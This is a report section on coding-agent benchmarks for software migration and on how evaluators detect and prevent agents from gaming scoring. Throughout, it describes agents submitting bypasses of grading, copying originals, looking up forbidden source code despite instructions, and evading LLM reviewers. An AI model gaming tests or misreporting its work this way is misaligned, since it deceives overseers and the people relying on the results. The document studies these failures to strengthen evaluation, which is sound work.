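In a migration, an agent can pass the tests without even fitting its code to them. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 open-source projects to move to a different language, framework, platform or build system. One task was to rewrite a C library in Rust, and another was to move a website from the Vue framework to React. Each agent had the original repository, the tools for both versions and 6 to 30 hours, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the tests.

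The expected results come from running the original program, so the original passes every test. An agent that returns the original program unchanged therefore gets full marks, no matter how many tests are added. Bug-fixing benchmarks don't have this problem, because at least one test fails until the agent fixes the bug.

Hong and colleagues therefore evaluate each submission in three stages:

1. A migration audit checks whether the new technology has really replaced the old. GPT-5.6 Sol reads both versions of the source code and answers a list of questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. A single failed question gives the whole submission a score of zero.
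2. The fixed tests compare the behaviour of the two programs. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks, and a submission has to pass every check for its task.
3. Six other coding agents get an hour each to find a difference that the fixed tests missed. An opinion isn't enough. They have to supply a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

Eight models, four of them at several effort settings, made 520 attempts in total. The table shows how many were left after each stage.

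| Type of migration | Attempts | Passed the audit | Also passed all fixed tests | Also withstood all six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 520 | 340 (65.4%) | 88 (16.9%) | 28 (5.4%) |

Thirteen of the 20 tasks had no successful attempt. With the fixed tests alone, 118 attempts (22.7 percent) would have counted as perfect, including 30 that failed the audit. The audit also changes the ranking of some models. Qwen 3.8 Max had six perfect test results in 20 attempts and Kimi K3 had five, but the audit rejected four of Qwen's six and none of Kimi's.

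The paper describes the 30 attempts as having skipped the migration, but not all of them did. Five are versions of cmark, a C library that converts Markdown text. In one, Claude Opus 5 passed all 4,184 checks and seven of the eight audit questions, including the one about compiling C. It scored zero because it failed the last question: its Rust code copied the structure of the C code, with the same manual handling of memory. This version would have offered little to someone who wanted Rust for its memory safety, but it might have satisfied someone who only wanted to stop maintaining C code.

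Far more attempts did the migration but failed a test than skipped the migration. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 252 failed at least one fixed test. More than half of the 340 passed at least 99 percent of their checks, and 18 failed exactly one. In the move from Vue to React, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The remaining check failed because the address of the home page had changed, which would break existing bookmarks.

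The six agents found a difference in 60 of the 88 remaining submissions. In one of them, an extra space in a request header sent an uploaded file to the wrong part of the program. The two agents that ran Claude Opus 5 each found a difference in more than half of the submissions, while the other four each found one in 22 to 26 percent. Without the two stronger agents, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28, so fewer than 28 would probably pass against a stronger group of agents.

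The benchmark's overall score is more lenient than these counts. A submission that passes the first two stages gets 40 points out of 100, plus 10 for each of the six agents that finds nothing. Claude Opus 5 leads with an average of 47.0 points at its second-highest effort setting, but only 5 of its 20 submissions at that setting passed all three stages.

### How often agents try to evade the scoring

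*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate evasion in 1,300 runs of 20 tasks that take hours, including building a chat service like Slack and a payment service that works with Stripe's own client library. A language model read the record of each run and the submitted files, and rated how suspicious they were. It flagged 13.8 percent of runs for at least one step towards exploiting the scoring, and 10.2 percent (132 runs) for a clear bypass in the submitted work. None of the 132 received a passing score.

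GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0 percent of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent, with 200 runs per model. If every bypass had worked, GPT-5.5's pass rate would have risen by 26 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by half a point. A benchmark with weak defences could therefore rank models partly by how often they cheat.

No detected bypass succeeded, but a bypass that left no trace would have looked like an honest pass. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if the model that reviewed the runs rarely flagged honest agents.

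### Measures against exploitation

Held-out tests are good at catching code that fits only the visible cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no clear exploit that passed all the tests on unambiguous problems, and it suggests using held-out tests as a first filter before a language model reviews the runs. But a failed held-out test can mean either an exploit or a bug, and an agent that submits the original program unchanged passes held-out tests as easily as visible ones.

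In ImpossibleBench, hiding every test reduced violations to almost zero but also lowered scores on the normal tasks, since developers usually have tests to work with. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores, but agents could still write code for particular test cases. Most SWE-Marathon tasks supply some visible tests for development and keep stricter ones for the final score.

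Instructions alone don't keep agents away from forbidden material, but an isolated environment does. In ProgramBench, agents with internet access often looked up the original source code even though the prompt prohibited cheating. On the Agents on Rails feature tickets, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 37 percent at maximum effort, but 17 percent after Kryukov and Petrov secured the environment and repeated the run.

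Cutting off the network is not enough, however, because all the attempted exploits that Desai and colleagues identified took place inside the agent's own environment. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by scoring the software outside that environment. Hong and colleagues, for instance, collect only the source code, rebuild it in a fresh environment and keep the tests where the agent can't access them. SWE-Marathon's developers also had agents attack the tasks before release and fixed 12 weaknesses, but this finds only the exploits that those agents try.

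Isolation also cannot remove what a model remembers from training. Yang and colleagues tried to limit the use of such memory in ProgramBench by requiring models to write in a different programming language from the original program's. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, while those of three GPT models rose by 4.2 percent each. Memory may have helped the Claude models, but the new language could also have made the task harder for some models and easier for others.

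Reviewing what the agent did can reveal exploits that the tests miss, but the reviewer may not recognise them. In ImpossibleBench, language models detected 86 to 89 percent of violations on the small problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where the runs are more complex. When nine models reviewed the ProgramBench runs in which agents had internet access, they disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks attempted by the three models that cheated often.

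Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. Two reviewer models in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. On 25 cases, mostly chosen for their difficulty, both matched the human verdict only 19 times.

An audit like the one in SWE Refactor Bench examines how the submitted program produces its results. Two outside researchers also judged 156 of the submissions, and the audit agreed with them on 140. The audit was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. Such an audit needs a rule about how the program should work, such as "no C code". Many customers who order a new application have no such rule and would accept any code that behaves correctly.

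### Whether broader tests help

Agents can exploit end-to-end tests too. The fake to-do service at the start of this section passes a test that uses the application from the outside. SWE-Marathon recorded attempts to evade a suite of 370 browser tests.

Broader tests make faking harder. If a test generates a new item on every run, adds it, restarts the service and then requests the list, hardcoded answers fail. The easiest way to pass is to write a service that saves its items. Tests that combine features also make faking harder, because an agent would need a separate fake for every combination.

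The benefit is smaller if the agent can see the broader tests. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that such tests help when the agent could do the work but had no indication that it was required, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

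Adding more tests doesn't protect against an agent that interferes with the grading, since one successful change can turn every failure into a pass. It doesn't help detect a copied program either. The unchanged originals in SWE Refactor Bench would pass all 130,118 checks, and would still pass if there were ten times as many.
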